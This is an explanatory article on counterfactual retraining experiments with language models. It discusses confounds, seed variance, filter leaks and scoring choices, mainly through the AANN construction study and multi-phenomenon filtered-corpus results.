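# Confounds, seed variance and cost in counterfactual retraining experiments on neural networks

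## What a counterfactual retraining experiment measures

A counterfactual retraining experiment tests what a neural network learned from a particular part of its training data. Researchers alter that part, train a new network on the altered data, and compare it with a network trained on the original. If a language model trained without a certain kind of sentence lacks an ability that the original model has, those sentences probably had something to do with the ability. The result is hard to interpret because removing the sentences changes more than the one thing the researcher is studying, and because two networks trained on the same data also turn out different.

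### Pretraining, seeds and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For a language model, the first and longest stage of training is pretraining. A program cuts a large body of text (the corpus) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures the prediction error, and is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The token budget is the total number of tokens a model trains on, counting repeats, so a budget of 100 million tokens can mean 100 million tokens of text used once or 10 million used ten times.

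Training starts from random weights and uses the text in a shuffled order. A number called the seed fixes both random choices. If a researcher changes only the seed, training produces a network with different weights and somewhat different test scores. Seed variance is how much a measured result varies between runs that differ only in seed. Teams also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at various points in training.

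### An invented example: removing the reflexive pronouns

English reflexive pronouns (himself, herself, themselves) must agree with the noun they refer to, as in "The girl hurt herself," not "The girl hurt himself." Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has to read reflexive pronouns to learn this rule. A search program finds every sentence with a reflexive pronoun in her 100-million-token corpus, and these sentences total 2 million tokens. They are her target data, the training examples an experiment removes or changes because they contain the phenomenon under study. She trains one network on the whole corpus and another on the remaining 98 million tokens, then tests both.

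The test consists of minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not, like the two about the girl. The researcher scores a pair by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the acceptable sentence $x^+$ and the unacceptable one $x^-$:

$$m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-)$$

If this margin is positive, the pair counts as correct. The model's accuracy is the share of correct pairs, and guessing would give 50 percent.

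Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set up an experiment of this form, with reflexives as one of their phenomena. Before they remove a phenomenon, they require that a filter can pick it out and that the network learns it from particular examples, rather than piecing it together from many sentences that each lack it. They concede that this is an idealisation, and reflexives show why. "The girl hurt her knee" contains no reflexive, yet it ties "girl" to "her", which is half of "herself". Direct evidence is training examples that contain the phenomenon, and indirect evidence is training examples that don't contain it but still help a network learn it. If a network trained without reflexives still passes the test, it may have learned them from indirect evidence, or the filter may only have missed some.

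Retraining is a blunt instrument for finding out which sentences matter, since testing them one at a time would take one training run per sentence. An influence function is a cheaper substitute: an estimate of how a model's output would change if a training example were given more or less weight. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, write the estimated change in some measured quantity $f$ when sentence $i$ is left out as

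$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

$\hat\theta$ is the trained weights and $N$ is the number of training sentences. The gradient $g_i$ is a vector describing how the loss on sentence $i$ changes as each weight changes, $q$ is the same for $f$, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average loss. The formula is reliable when the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and training has reached the bottom of it. Neural networks meet neither condition, so Dai and colleagues read the score as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a forecast of what retraining would do. They use the score to choose which sentences to remove, then retrain to check the choice.

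### The effect and the specific effect

Write $A(D, s)$ for the test score of a network after training on data $D$ with seed $s$. The quantity of interest is the average over all the seeds one might have drawn:

$$M(D) = \mathbb{E}_s[A(D, s)]$$

Call the target data $T$ and the corpus without them $D_{-T}$. The effect of removing the target data is the expected score after training on the altered corpus minus the expected score after training on the original:

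$$\Delta = M(D_{-T}) - M(D)$$

Researchers can't run every seed, so they train with a few and average the results. If five networks trained on the full corpus average 90 percent on the reflexive test and five trained without reflexives average 68 percent, the estimated effect of removing reflexives is −22 percentage points.

Some of those 22 points may have nothing to do with reflexives, because a network that reads less text of any kind will tend to do a little worse. The standard remedy is matched random removal, a control condition that removes the same amount of similar but unrelated data. How similar is up to the researcher. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a study of image generators, uses random deletion at the same ratio to control for the generic effect of a smaller training set. Dai and colleagues go further and swap each sentence for a random one of the same length and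 similar average word frequency. With $R$ for the randomly removed data, the specific effect is what remains of the effect after subtracting the change that random removal causes:

$$\Delta_{\text{spec}} = \Delta - [M(D_{-R}) - M(D)] = M(D_{-T}) - M(D_{-R})$$

If the networks that lost 2 million random tokens average 87 percent, random removal cost 3 points and the specific effect is −19. ($R$ is itself one random draw among many, so strictly the average should run over several draws of it too.)

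The original corpus cancels out of the last expression, but the runs on it are still worth paying for, even on a tight budget. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether the full-corpus network ever learned the rule. If that network's accuracy was only 55 percent, it had little room to fall when the data changed.

Choosing what to match the control on is a matter of judgement. If the control removes random sentences of the right length, the specific effect still includes the effect of everything else peculiar to sentences with reflexives. If it removes sentences with similar content, such as those about children hurting their own knees, it also removes indirect evidence about reflexives, and the subtraction hides part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. A tight match is suited to testing whether sentences with reflexives matter more than similar sentences, and a loose match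 to testing whether they matter more than any other text of the same length.

Researchers can reduce noise with a paired design, in which each altered-data run shares its seed or starting checkpoint with one baseline run. If the initial weights happen to raise both runs' scores, subtracting one score from the other removes that effect. Studies differ in how much the paired runs share. Dai and colleagues reuse both the initial weights and the data order of the baseline, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues share the initial weights but order the data independently. Even a shared order is only approximate when sentences are removed from the training data, because the batches no longer line up.

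### One trained model or the training procedure

A claim from a retraining experiment can be about one trained network ("removing reflexives lowered this model's score by 22 points") or about a training procedure ("removing reflexives lowers the scores of models trained this way by 22 points on average"). *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for BERT, a widely used Google language model that many researchers had studied through a single published checkpoint. The paper calls the checkpoint an artifact, and its definition of the procedure includes the architecture, training data, weight initialization and loss function. Findings about the artifact may not hold for the procedure. To put error bars on claims about the procedure, the paper introduces the multi-bootstrap, which resamples both the seeds and the test items.

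*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) states the same idea more bluntly. Retraining on identical data generally gives a different model, so the result of training is a random variable, and a dataset determines a distribution over models. On that view, $M(D)$ is the mean of the distribution's test scores. The mean doesn't show how those scores are spread. An average of 68 percent might come from five networks near 68, or from some that learned the rule and some that didn't.

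Someone debugging a deployed model has good reason to ask how the training data affected that particular model. *MAGIC* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, single-model data attribution, in which all randomness is fixed and outputs vary only with the weight on each training example. Averaging the results over many seeds gives a claim about the training procedure rather than about one model.

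Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, mostly study finished models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this to the high cost of retraining a large language model from scratch. Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers behind the BERT copies, has argued for years that this focus is a mistake. *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, argues that it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis without looking at how a system developed. Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that structures that look important may be vestigial, left over from an earlier stage of training and no longer in use.

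A feature is an internal pattern that tracks something such as the gender of the subject, and asking where it came from is asking about the training procedure. Suppose a researcher finds a gender feature in one checkpoint, retrains once without reflexives, and can't find the feature in the new network. The missing sentences may have produced it, or the new run, with its own random start, might have handled gender differently even with every reflexive in place. Distinguishing these explanations takes several runs per condition. Because different initial weights generally put the feature somewhere else in the network, she also has to identify it by what it does rather than by its location.

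Even a perfectly measured average doesn't show which data the original network learned from. Suppose $\Delta$ is zero, so networks learn agreement just as well without reflexives. The original network may still have learned agreement mostly from reflexive sentences, with indirect evidence becoming important only when those sentences were removed. The experiment measures whether removing data changes the outcome, and when either of two sources of evidence is sufficient, removing just one doesn't change it.

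### What can distort the result

Removing sentences with reflexive pronouns also removes the content that tends to occur with them. These sentences tend to be about people, and many pair a gendered noun with a gendered pronoun. Without them, the network sees fewer examples of words like "nephew" and "duchess", and of verbs people use reflexively, like "pride" and "behave". It may then fail on "The duchess hurt herself" because it has learned too little about the word "duchess". This correlated content usually makes the effect of removing reflexives look too large. The effect can instead look too small if the removed text was of poor quality, such as garbled scans, because removing it improves the network generally. Matched random removal controls only for the correlated content that the researcher thought to match on.

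Training on 98 million tokens instead of 100 million weakens the network slightly, which exaggerates the effect of the removed sentences. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) restores the token count by repeating other sentences. If these include "The girl hurt her knee", the altered corpus has extra indirect evidence and the effect shrinks. This hardly matters when 2 percent of the corpus is replaced, but could matter a lot at 30 percent.

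The invented experiment changes word frequencies by removing "himself" and "herself" altogether. A network that has never seen either word may score near 50 percent for that reason alone, and the researcher would mistake missing vocabulary for missing grammar, which inflates the effect. Word frequency can also shrink the effect. If "himself" is much more common than "herself" in the original corpus, the full-corpus network may favour "himself" even where the grammar rules it out, and removing both words removes that bias. Misra and Mahowald correct for frequency by dividing each probability by the one that a simple word-counting model trained on the same altered corpus would give, but this helps little when a word's count is zero. The researcher could keep the words familiar by retaining emphatic uses, as in "The girl herself opened the door", but those sentences also show agreement.

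A leak is evidence for the phenomenon that stays in the training data after filtering, through missed examples, paraphrases or correlated text. For example, a search for reflexive pronouns may miss "him self" or a pronoun split by a line break, and a grammar guide may explain the rule in words. Indirect evidence counts as a leak if the aim was to remove every trace of the phenomenon, but if the aim was to see what the network can learn without direct examples, learning from indirect evidence is a finding. Leaks usually pull the measured effect of filtering towards zero, and the researcher then credits the network with generalising when it had learned from the leaked evidence. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, suggest that their filters for passive sentences may have removed the clear examples and left the complicated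 ones, which could mislead a network as easily as help it.

**Seed variance.** Noise between runs is easy to underestimate because it has no preferred direction. Suppose the standard deviation of scores between seeds is 5 points and the true effect is −3. With one independent run on each corpus, the difference has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so if the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one such experiment in three will show that removing reflexives improved the score. If researchers mostly publish the striking differences, the published effects will also be too large on average. More runs reduce the noise, and standard sample-size formulas give the number needed. Extra runs don't fix the other four problems, so a biased comparison remains biased even with fifty seeds.

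### Controlled rearing

Linguists call this method filtered corpus training or controlled rearing. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues introduced the first name in *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (2024). Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, define controlled rearing as manipulating the data while holding the model constant. The term controlled rearing comes from experiments on animals. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains that chicks suit these experiments because they can walk on their first day, so an experimenter can raise them without a mother and control everything they see. The macaque experiment in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* is closer to a filtered corpus. For a year, caretakers wore masks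 that hid their faces but left their hands and bodies visible, and scientists then scanned the monkeys' brains. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* applies that design to an image-recognition network by withholding faces from its training.

Deprivation experiments in ethology have some of the same pitfalls. Konrad Lorenz wanted to identify innate behaviour by depriving a young animal of a specific piece of information, for example by keeping a stickleback from learning that its rivals have red bellies. Senchuk (1986), *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, describes the difficulties. Lorenz himself admitted that when a deprived animal fails the test, the experimenter may have withheld "building stones" that the behaviour needs along with the information, which is the problem of correlated content. Senchuk adds an imaginary chick that learns from red spots on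 the inside of its eggshell, which a linguist would call a leak. When it hatches and at once pecks at red seeds, the behaviour looks like instinct because the chick has never seen a red seed.

Lorenz also worried that an animal might suddenly learn the answer during the test itself. This is less of a concern with a network, because its weights stay fixed while the researcher runs the minimal pairs. She can also give a second network the same initial weights as the first and change only the training data, which nobody can do with a chick.

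## Removing one rare English construction from a 100-million-word corpus

The reflexive experiment was hypothetical, but Misra and Mahowald ran a real one with a similar design. They studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which linguists call AANNs (article, adjective, numeral, noun). These phrases are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and a numeral normally comes before an adjective, as in "five beautiful days". AANNs are also rare, so a network that accepts new ones may have memorised a handful of examples or may have learned the pattern from other sentences. Removing every AANN from the training data and retraining should show which. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP 2024, a conference on language processing, and describes its controls in enough detail for a reader to test them.

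### The corpus, the networks and the test

The corpus was BabyLM, 100 million tokens compiled for a competition in training language models on a human-sized amount of text. It contains about 11.5 million utterances from transcribed speech to children, film subtitles, children's books, Wikipedia and several other sources. The networks used the OPT design, with 12 layers and 97 million weights, and were trained for up to 20 passes over the corpus, or 2 billion tokens.

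For each version of the corpus, Misra and Mahowald trained four networks with different learning rates. They kept the rate that did best on held-out text, then trained two more networks at that rate with new seeds. Every reported result is an average over these three runs. They trained 114 networks in all, each taking 21 hours on one graphics processor.

The test had 2,027 sentences, each containing an AANN that human raters had scored above 7 on a 10-point acceptability scale. None of those AANNs occurred in the training corpus. Each sentence came with four corrupted versions. For "a beautiful five days" these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A network got the item right only if it scored the real phrase above all four.

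Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent, the probability of winning four independent coin flips. But the four comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same score for the real phrase. If a network scored the five phrases at random, the real phrase would score highest 20 percent of the time. The main results are well above both figures, though the margin is smaller than the "40.75 points above chance" the paper reports.

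Networks trained on the full corpus scored about 70 percent. The filter found 2,448 AANNs, in about 0.02 percent of utterances, and networks trained without them scored 47 percent. Removing them therefore lowered the score by about 23 points, a large effect for so little text. Misra and Mahowald were more interested in the 47 percent, because it suggests that networks learn much of the pattern without seeing an example of it. People accept "a beautiful five days" but reject "a blue five pencils", and the networks trained without AANNs also gave lower scores to phrases like the second.

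### What each control is for

Misra and Mahowald repeated other utterances until each altered corpus was as long as the original, so that a shorter corpus wouldn't lower the scores. The repetition hardly matters for the removal of 2,448 phrases from 11.5 million utterances. It matters more for their largest removal, 571,874 cases of an article followed by an adjective, or about one for every 20 utterances.

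Repeating text restores the amount of training but not the amount of distinct text. A network that reads the corpus 20 times meets a duplicated sentence 40 times, and the extra readings probably teach it less than new sentences would. Topping up also raises the share of whatever stayed in the corpus. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) suggests that this can matter for rare phenomena. Its filter removed many ordinary questions, which changed the share of questions with "wanna" among those left, and the paper proposes that this share may matter more than the number of related sentences. In the same study, networks got better at forming questions after the filter removed direct evidence for the rule, possibly because the removed sentences were complex and the remaining corpus was easier to learn from.

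**Random removal.** Topping up can't replace lost content, so Misra and Mahowald also trained networks on a corpus missing a random set of utterances as large as the biggest ablation (an ablation is the removal of one chosen ingredient). The random set spared all the phenomena under study. This control removes more than the smaller ablations do, so exceeding its effect is a demanding test for them. The smallest, apart from the removal of the AANNs themselves, took out only 15,781 cases. But the random set matches the ablated sentences only loosely, because sentences with an article, an adjective and a noun are probably longer and more descriptive than a random sample of subtitles and child-directed speech.

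**A score corrected for word frequency.** Removing half a million article-adjective sequences makes adjectives rarer, and that alone lowers the probability of any phrase with an adjective in it. The paper's correction for this is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. For a phrase $C$ of $|C|$ tokens it is

$$\text{SLOR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\log\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{prefix})}{p_u(C)}$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability the network gives to the phrase given the words before it, and $p_u$ is the product of the tokens' individual frequencies in the same altered corpus. If filtering halves the frequency of "beautiful" and the network's probability for the word also halves, the ratio does not change.

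The correction matters more when comparing scores for the same phrase from networks trained on different corpora than when comparing phrases within a single test item. "A beautiful five days" and "a five beautiful days" contain the same words, so $p_u$ and the length are identical and the comparison depends only on the network's raw probabilities. The correction affects comparisons with the three corruptions that drop a word, because dividing by $p_u$ gives more credit to rare words. The 70 and 47 percent therefore depend partly on the choice of score. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR worked poorly with its own models, although Lau and colleagues had earlier found it the best predictor of human judgments. The results for two larger models, 78 percent for GPT-2 XL and 83 percent for Llama-2-7B, aren't directly comparable with the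 70 and 47 percent, because Misra and Mahowald had no word frequencies for the larger models' training data and had to use plain log-probabilities.

A 4-gram model predicts each word from the three before it by counting sequences in the corpus. If such a model passed the test, the network might only be repeating short strings it had seen. Both the 2-gram and the 4-gram model scored 0 percent, which is worse than guessing, so they must consistently prefer one of the corrupted phrases. This rules out memorised word strings as the explanation, but not local patterns over kinds of words, such as "an adjective often follows *a*" and "a plural noun often follows a numeral", which a network can apply to words it has never seen together. Sindlinger and colleagues similarly question whether the results of filtered-corpus studies in general reflect generalisation or leftover local co-occurrences.

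Misra and Mahowald tested whether networks would learn any arrangement of an article, an adjective, a numeral and a noun. They replaced every detected AANN with the same words in an order English doesn't allow, either "a five beautiful days" (ANAN) or "five beautiful a days" (NAAN), and wrote matching tests. Networks trained on the NAAN version of the corpus scored 37 percent on new NAAN phrases and about 43 percent on real AANNs, which the filter had removed from that corpus. This is good evidence that other English sentences help networks learn the AANN pattern.

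### Which other sentences help

Misra and Mahowald had four guesses about what those other sentences were, and removed each kind in turn, along with the AANNs.

| Removed along with the AANNs | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any determiner in place of "a" | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 |
| "A" with "few", "couple", "dozen" | "a few plums" | 55,373 |
| The "a few" cases plus plural measures treated as singular | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 |
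| Surplus of adjectives over numerals after "a" | evens out the two frequencies | 571,874 |

Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars" had almost no effect. The other three removals lowered the networks' scores for AANNs substantially, and more than random removal did. Removing the measure phrases made unseen AANNs 36.5 percent less likely on average. In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Misra and Mahowald reported 40 percent accuracy for this condition, against 54 percent when they removed only the AANNs. Removing related phrases had much less effect when the AANNs stayed in the corpus.

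Some of what the test counts as knowledge of AANNs is probably a preference for adjectives after articles, which could explain the drop after evening out adjectives and numerals. In the original corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do, so a network that learned only this could prefer "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days". Evening out adjectives and numerals also strongly affected the 4-gram models, while the other removals barely affected them. The measure-phrase result is more interesting because counts of short word sequences don't explain it.

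Choosing candidates by hand also limits what a researcher can find, since she can remove only the sentences she thought of. Dai and colleagues choose candidates with influence scores instead.

### How many AANNs the filter missed

All of this assumes that the filter found nearly every AANN. The filter was a pattern-matching program that ran over text labelled with parts of speech, and Misra and Mahowald improved it in rounds. In each round they used a much looser search to pull out utterances that might contain an AANN, read a sample by hand, and counted how many of the genuine cases the filter had caught. The first filter caught 29 of 49, and the second caught 18 of 24 in a new sample. They stopped after the third, which caught 17 of 18 in another.

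A recall of 17 in 18 is 94 percent, but 18 is a small sample. If the filter's true recall is $r$ and it catches or misses each AANN independently, the probability that it catches at least 17 of 18 is

$$P(X \ge 17) = 18\,r^{17}(1-r) + r^{18}$$

The usual exact 95 percent interval starts at the value of $r$ for which this probability is 2.5 percent, which is about 0.727. It ends where the probability of catching 17 or fewer is 2.5 percent, at about 0.999. So the sample is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 73 percent to nearly 100 percent. If all 2,448 detected phrases are genuine, the number still in the corpus is

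$$\text{missed} = 2448 \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

| True recall | AANNs left in the corpus |
|---|---|
| 94.4% (17 of 18) | 144 |
| 89.1% | 300 |
| 72.7% (lower end of the interval) | 919 |

Misra and Mahowald treated 300 as "a conservatively high number" of missed phrases. That is about twice the best estimate, but it isn't an upper bound. If the filter had missed 300, it would still have caught at least 17 of 18 phrases about 40 percent of the time.

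The calculation's assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. If some of the 2,448 detections are false matches, the estimated number of missed phrases falls in proportion. The single miss was a phrase with "pound" instead of "pounds", and Misra and Mahowald doubt that it counts as an AANN. Leaving it out gives 17 of 17, which raises the lower end of the interval to about 80 percent, but nearly 600 phrases could still have been missed.

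Other assumptions make the estimate too optimistic. The hand-checked sample contains only phrases that the loose search could find. That search required a recognisable numeral and a plural noun, so both the filter and the check on it would miss a misspelled number. Stopping at the first good result also favours a lucky sample. Checking a second sample of the same size would have helped guard against this, and would have meant reading only another thousand utterances. If the filter had again caught 17 of 18, the ceiling would have fallen from about 900 to about 560.

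### Testing the pollution control

Misra and Mahowald knew that their filter could miss some AANNs, so they designed a control. They replaced 300 AANNs in the original corpus with scrambled phrases, which stood in for the AANNs a filter might miss, and retrained. If 300 stray examples were enough to teach a pattern, the new networks should have improved on the scrambled order and got worse on real AANNs. Neither change was noticeable in separate runs with ANAN and NAAN phrases. Misra and Mahowald concluded that imperfect recall doesn't drive their results.

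The number 300 is too low for a worst case. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the other 2,148 detected AANNs were still in the polluted corpus, so the network read about seven phrases in the normal order for every scrambled one. A leaked AANN in the filtered corpus has no such competition. In the test, "a beautiful five days" has to score higher than its corruptions, which include "a five beautiful days", while the matching ANAN item requires the opposite, so a network can't get both right. A network that gets 70 percent of the AANNs right can therefore get at most 30 percent of the matching ANAN items right, however much it learned from the planted phrases.

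Scrambled phrases may also be harder to learn than natural ones. The paper's results suggest this for NAAN. With all 2,448 AANNs replaced by NAAN phrases, networks reached only 37 percent on the NAAN test, while networks that had read no detected AANNs reached 47 percent on the AANN test. If thousands of NAAN examples teach a network so little, there is little reason to expect a visible effect from 300, and the lack of one is weak evidence of what 300 real AANNs would do. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) gives a more general reason to suspect that scrambles are harder to learn. The researchers rewrote noun phrases with several modifiers to keep only one, and the networks still came to prefer human-like orders. If networks favour some orders before they have read any direct examples, an arbitrary scramble like "five beautiful a days" starts at a disadvantage.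 The case is less clear for ANAN, because "five beautiful days" is normal English and only the article in front of it is wrong.

The two versions of the paper provide a rough natural experiment on real leaks. The filter improved between versions and detected 2,448 AANNs, up from 2,301, so the final version removed at least 147 phrases that the first had left in.

| Training corpus and test | First version | Final version |
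|---|---|---|
| Full corpus, tested on AANNs | about 70% | about 70% |
| AANNs removed, tested on AANNs | 54% | 47% |
| AANNs replaced by NAANs, tested on AANNs | about 54% | about 43% |
| AANNs replaced by NAANs, tested on NAANs | 36% | 37% |

Accuracy fell by 7 and 11 points in the two conditions where the filter was supposed to have removed every AANN, and hardly moved in the other two. One would expect this pattern if a few leaked phrases had been raising the scores. The evidence is not conclusive, because the networks in the final version were trained afresh and each figure averages only three of them. But based on the pollution control, 300 phrases should make almost no difference, and here the scores moved after a change that may have involved half as many.

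If the 7 points came entirely from those 147 phrases, and each further example raises a network's score less than the one before, then the 144 phrases that remain in the corpus by the best estimate are worth at least another 7 points. A network trained on no AANNs would then score about 40 percent or lower. If 900 phrases remain, the same reasoning puts the score near zero, which seems implausible given the rest of the paper, so either far fewer than 900 remain or part of the change between versions was noise. On the evidence available, the claim that networks learn something about AANNs from other sentences looks sound, but the figure of 47 percent looks too high.

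The leak may also have affected the experiment on related phrases. The filter for "a few days" looked for an indefinite article grammatically attached to a plural noun, and the article in "a beautiful five days" is attached to "days" in the same way. Unless the filter also required a word such as "few", it would have removed some of the AANNs that the main filter had missed, and part of the drop that Misra and Mahowald attribute to "a few days" would come from removing those AANNs.

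A better control would put real AANNs back into the filtered corpus in known numbers, say 150, 300 and 900, and measure how fast accuracy rises. Misra and Mahowald ran a similar experiment, in which they split the 2,448 phrases into a half with varied wording and a half with repetitive wording and trained networks on each. Both groups scored between networks that saw all the AANNs and networks that saw none, and varied wording generally helped more. This matters for leaks because the phrases a filter misses tend to be unusual. Earlier versions of the filter missed AANNs with participles, odd punctuation and extra hedging words, and a network may learn more from a few hundred of those than from a few hundred copies of "a good many years".

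### What three seeds can support

With three runs on each of two corpora, the difference between the averages must exceed about 2.3 times the standard deviation between seeds to be statistically significant in a standard t-test at the 5 percent level. (The multiplier is $2.78 \times \sqrt{2/3}$, and the test assumes normally distributed scores with the same spread on both corpora.) The paper's three most important gaps give different results under this rule.

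| Comparison | Gap | Seed standard deviation must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus against AANNs removed, both on AANNs | 23 points | about 10 points |
| AANNs without examples against NAANs with examples | 10 points | about 4.4 points |
| AANNs removed against AANNs replaced by NAANs, both on AANNs | 4 points | about 1.8 points |

The 23-point drop is reliable unless results vary very widely across seeds. The 10-point gap, which is the main evidence that networks learn AANNs more easily than scrambles, is reliable only if results are fairly stable across seeds. The 4-point gap is not evidence of a real difference. By the same rule, the 7-point drop between the two versions of the paper is reliable only if the standard deviation across seeds is below about 3 points.

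Three runs are also too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If three scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95 percent interval for the true value runs from about 1.6 to 19. With three runs in each group, a test that assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even if every run in one group beats every run in the other, because there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three.

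The seeds don't cover all of the variation. Misra and Mahowald tuned the learning rate separately for each corpus, so two conditions can differ in learning rate as well as in data. This is defensible, because a rate that suits one corpus may handicap another, but the comparison isn't a paired design. Only one of the three runs was selected during tuning for its score on held-out text. All three networks in the random-removal control trained on the same random draw of sentences.

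Using three seeds is still common in this kind of work. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained three networks for each of 96 artificial languages, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. A researcher can look for patterns across all 288 networks and so relies less on the three trained on any one language. Misra and Mahowald trained on 19 versions of one corpus, each meant to answer a different question, so each answer depends on its own three runs.

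## Filtering many grammatical phenomena, and why the results disagree

Misra and Mahowald studied a single construction, the AANN, which may be unusual. Patil and colleagues asked the same question about many constructions and found that networks do surprisingly well on those missing from their training text. Sindlinger and colleagues later filtered corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens, and some of their networks' scores fell from 75 percent to below 50. Most of the disagreement probably comes from what the filters removed and how the researchers scored the tests, though the two studies also differ in scale.

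### Small effects on a Wikipedia corpus

Patil and colleagues started from 83 million words of English Wikipedia and wrote a series of filters, each of which deletes the sentences with one grammatical construction. One filter removes sentences whose subject is modified by a prepositional phrase, such as "The books on the shelf are old," where the verb has to agree with "books" although "shelf" is the nearest noun. The remaining text still contains many simpler sentences, such as "The books are old." If a network trained on this text gets the harder sentences right, it has extended a rule from the simple case to one that was absent from its training data.

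Patil and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. They tested both on BLiMP, a benchmark made up of sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs generated from templates. The transformers predicted text better, but the two designs did about equally well on the filtered constructions. Patil and colleagues concluded that both can generalise from indirect evidence.

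Filters like the one for modified subjects deliberately leave much of the evidence for a rule in the training data. The data still contain the same nouns, verbs and agreement rule, and lack only one arrangement of them. Good performance after such a filter is therefore evidence that the network can extend a rule to a new arrangement, but not that it could learn the rule with no examples at all.

### Large effects at billions of tokens

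Sindlinger and colleagues built their filters to remove as much as possible. They tested four phenomena, including reflexives and negative polarity items (NPIs). NPIs are words such as "anymore" and "ever" that usually need a negation or a question around them, so "I'm not playing anymore" is fine and "I'm playing anymore" is not. The other two were sentences like "There are few cars" against "There are all cars", and what linguists call a wh-island effect, where "which" has to stay beside its noun in a question ("Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?").

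For reflexives and NPIs, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence containing one of the listed words, because hand checks showed that filters based on grammatical analysis missed too much. They kept grammatical filters for the other two phenomena. At each of four token budgets, they trained one GPT-2-style network on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus. The table gives percentage accuracy on minimal pairs before and after filtering.

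| Phenomenon | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 58.1 → 61.7 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
| NPIs | 34 → 18 | 41 → 26 | 73 → 46 | 86 → 54 |
| "There" with quantifiers | 91.7 → 68.5 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
| Wh-islands | 21.8 → 12.6 | 22.0 → 19.5 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

Accuracy fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. At the two larger budgets, it was around or below chance for everything except the "there" sentences. The NPI test has only 100 pairs, so 54 percent is well within the range of guessing. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, even though each number comes from a single seed.

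The exception is reflexives at 68 million tokens, where the filtered network scored 3.6 points higher than the full network. The filtered network alone answered 312 pairs correctly, and the full network alone answered 276. If each of those 588 pairs had been a coin flip, a gap this large would occur about one time in seven. So there is no good evidence that filtering helped, because the sampling of test items could explain the gap even without seed variance.

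In the wh-island row, the full network at 1.3 billion tokens was already below chance, at 39 percent, so the row shows less of a collapse than it appears to. Only a network trained on 5.6 billion tokens showed any sign of having learned the rule. The evidence on wh-islands therefore comes from a single pair of networks, and even the better of the two scored not far above 50 percent.

### Two ways of scoring a sentence

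Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sentence by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token makes the sum lower, so this rule favours the shorter sentence of a pair. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens can instead favour the longer one. They reported both scores, and the effect of filtering depends heavily on which one is used.

| Change in accuracy after filtering (points) | 68M | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
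|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives, summed | +3.6 | −2.7 | −44.2 | −25.1 |
| Reflexives, per token | −9.5 | −11.9 | −32.4 | −12.5 |
| NPIs, summed | −16 | −15 | −27 | −32 |
| NPIs, per token | −6 | −1 | −8 | −8 |

Under per-token scoring, the odd result at 68 million tokens disappears, and filtering hurts performance on reflexives at every token budget. The NPI result nearly disappears too. At 5.6 billion tokens, the filtered network scored 91 percent with per-token scoring and 54 percent with summed scoring.

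Sindlinger and colleagues think the 91 percent is spurious. The grammatical sentence in an NPI pair tends to be longer because it contains the extra "not", and per-token scoring favors longer sentences. But summed scoring favors shorter ones, which is probably why the full network at 68 million tokens scored only 34 percent, well below chance. The effect on NPIs could be 8 points or 32, and we can't tell which from this test. Pairs with equal numbers of tokens would avoid the problem. The "there" and wh-island pairs seem to be like this, since both scoring rules gave exactly the same scores for them, so the objection doesn't apply to those two rows of the main table.

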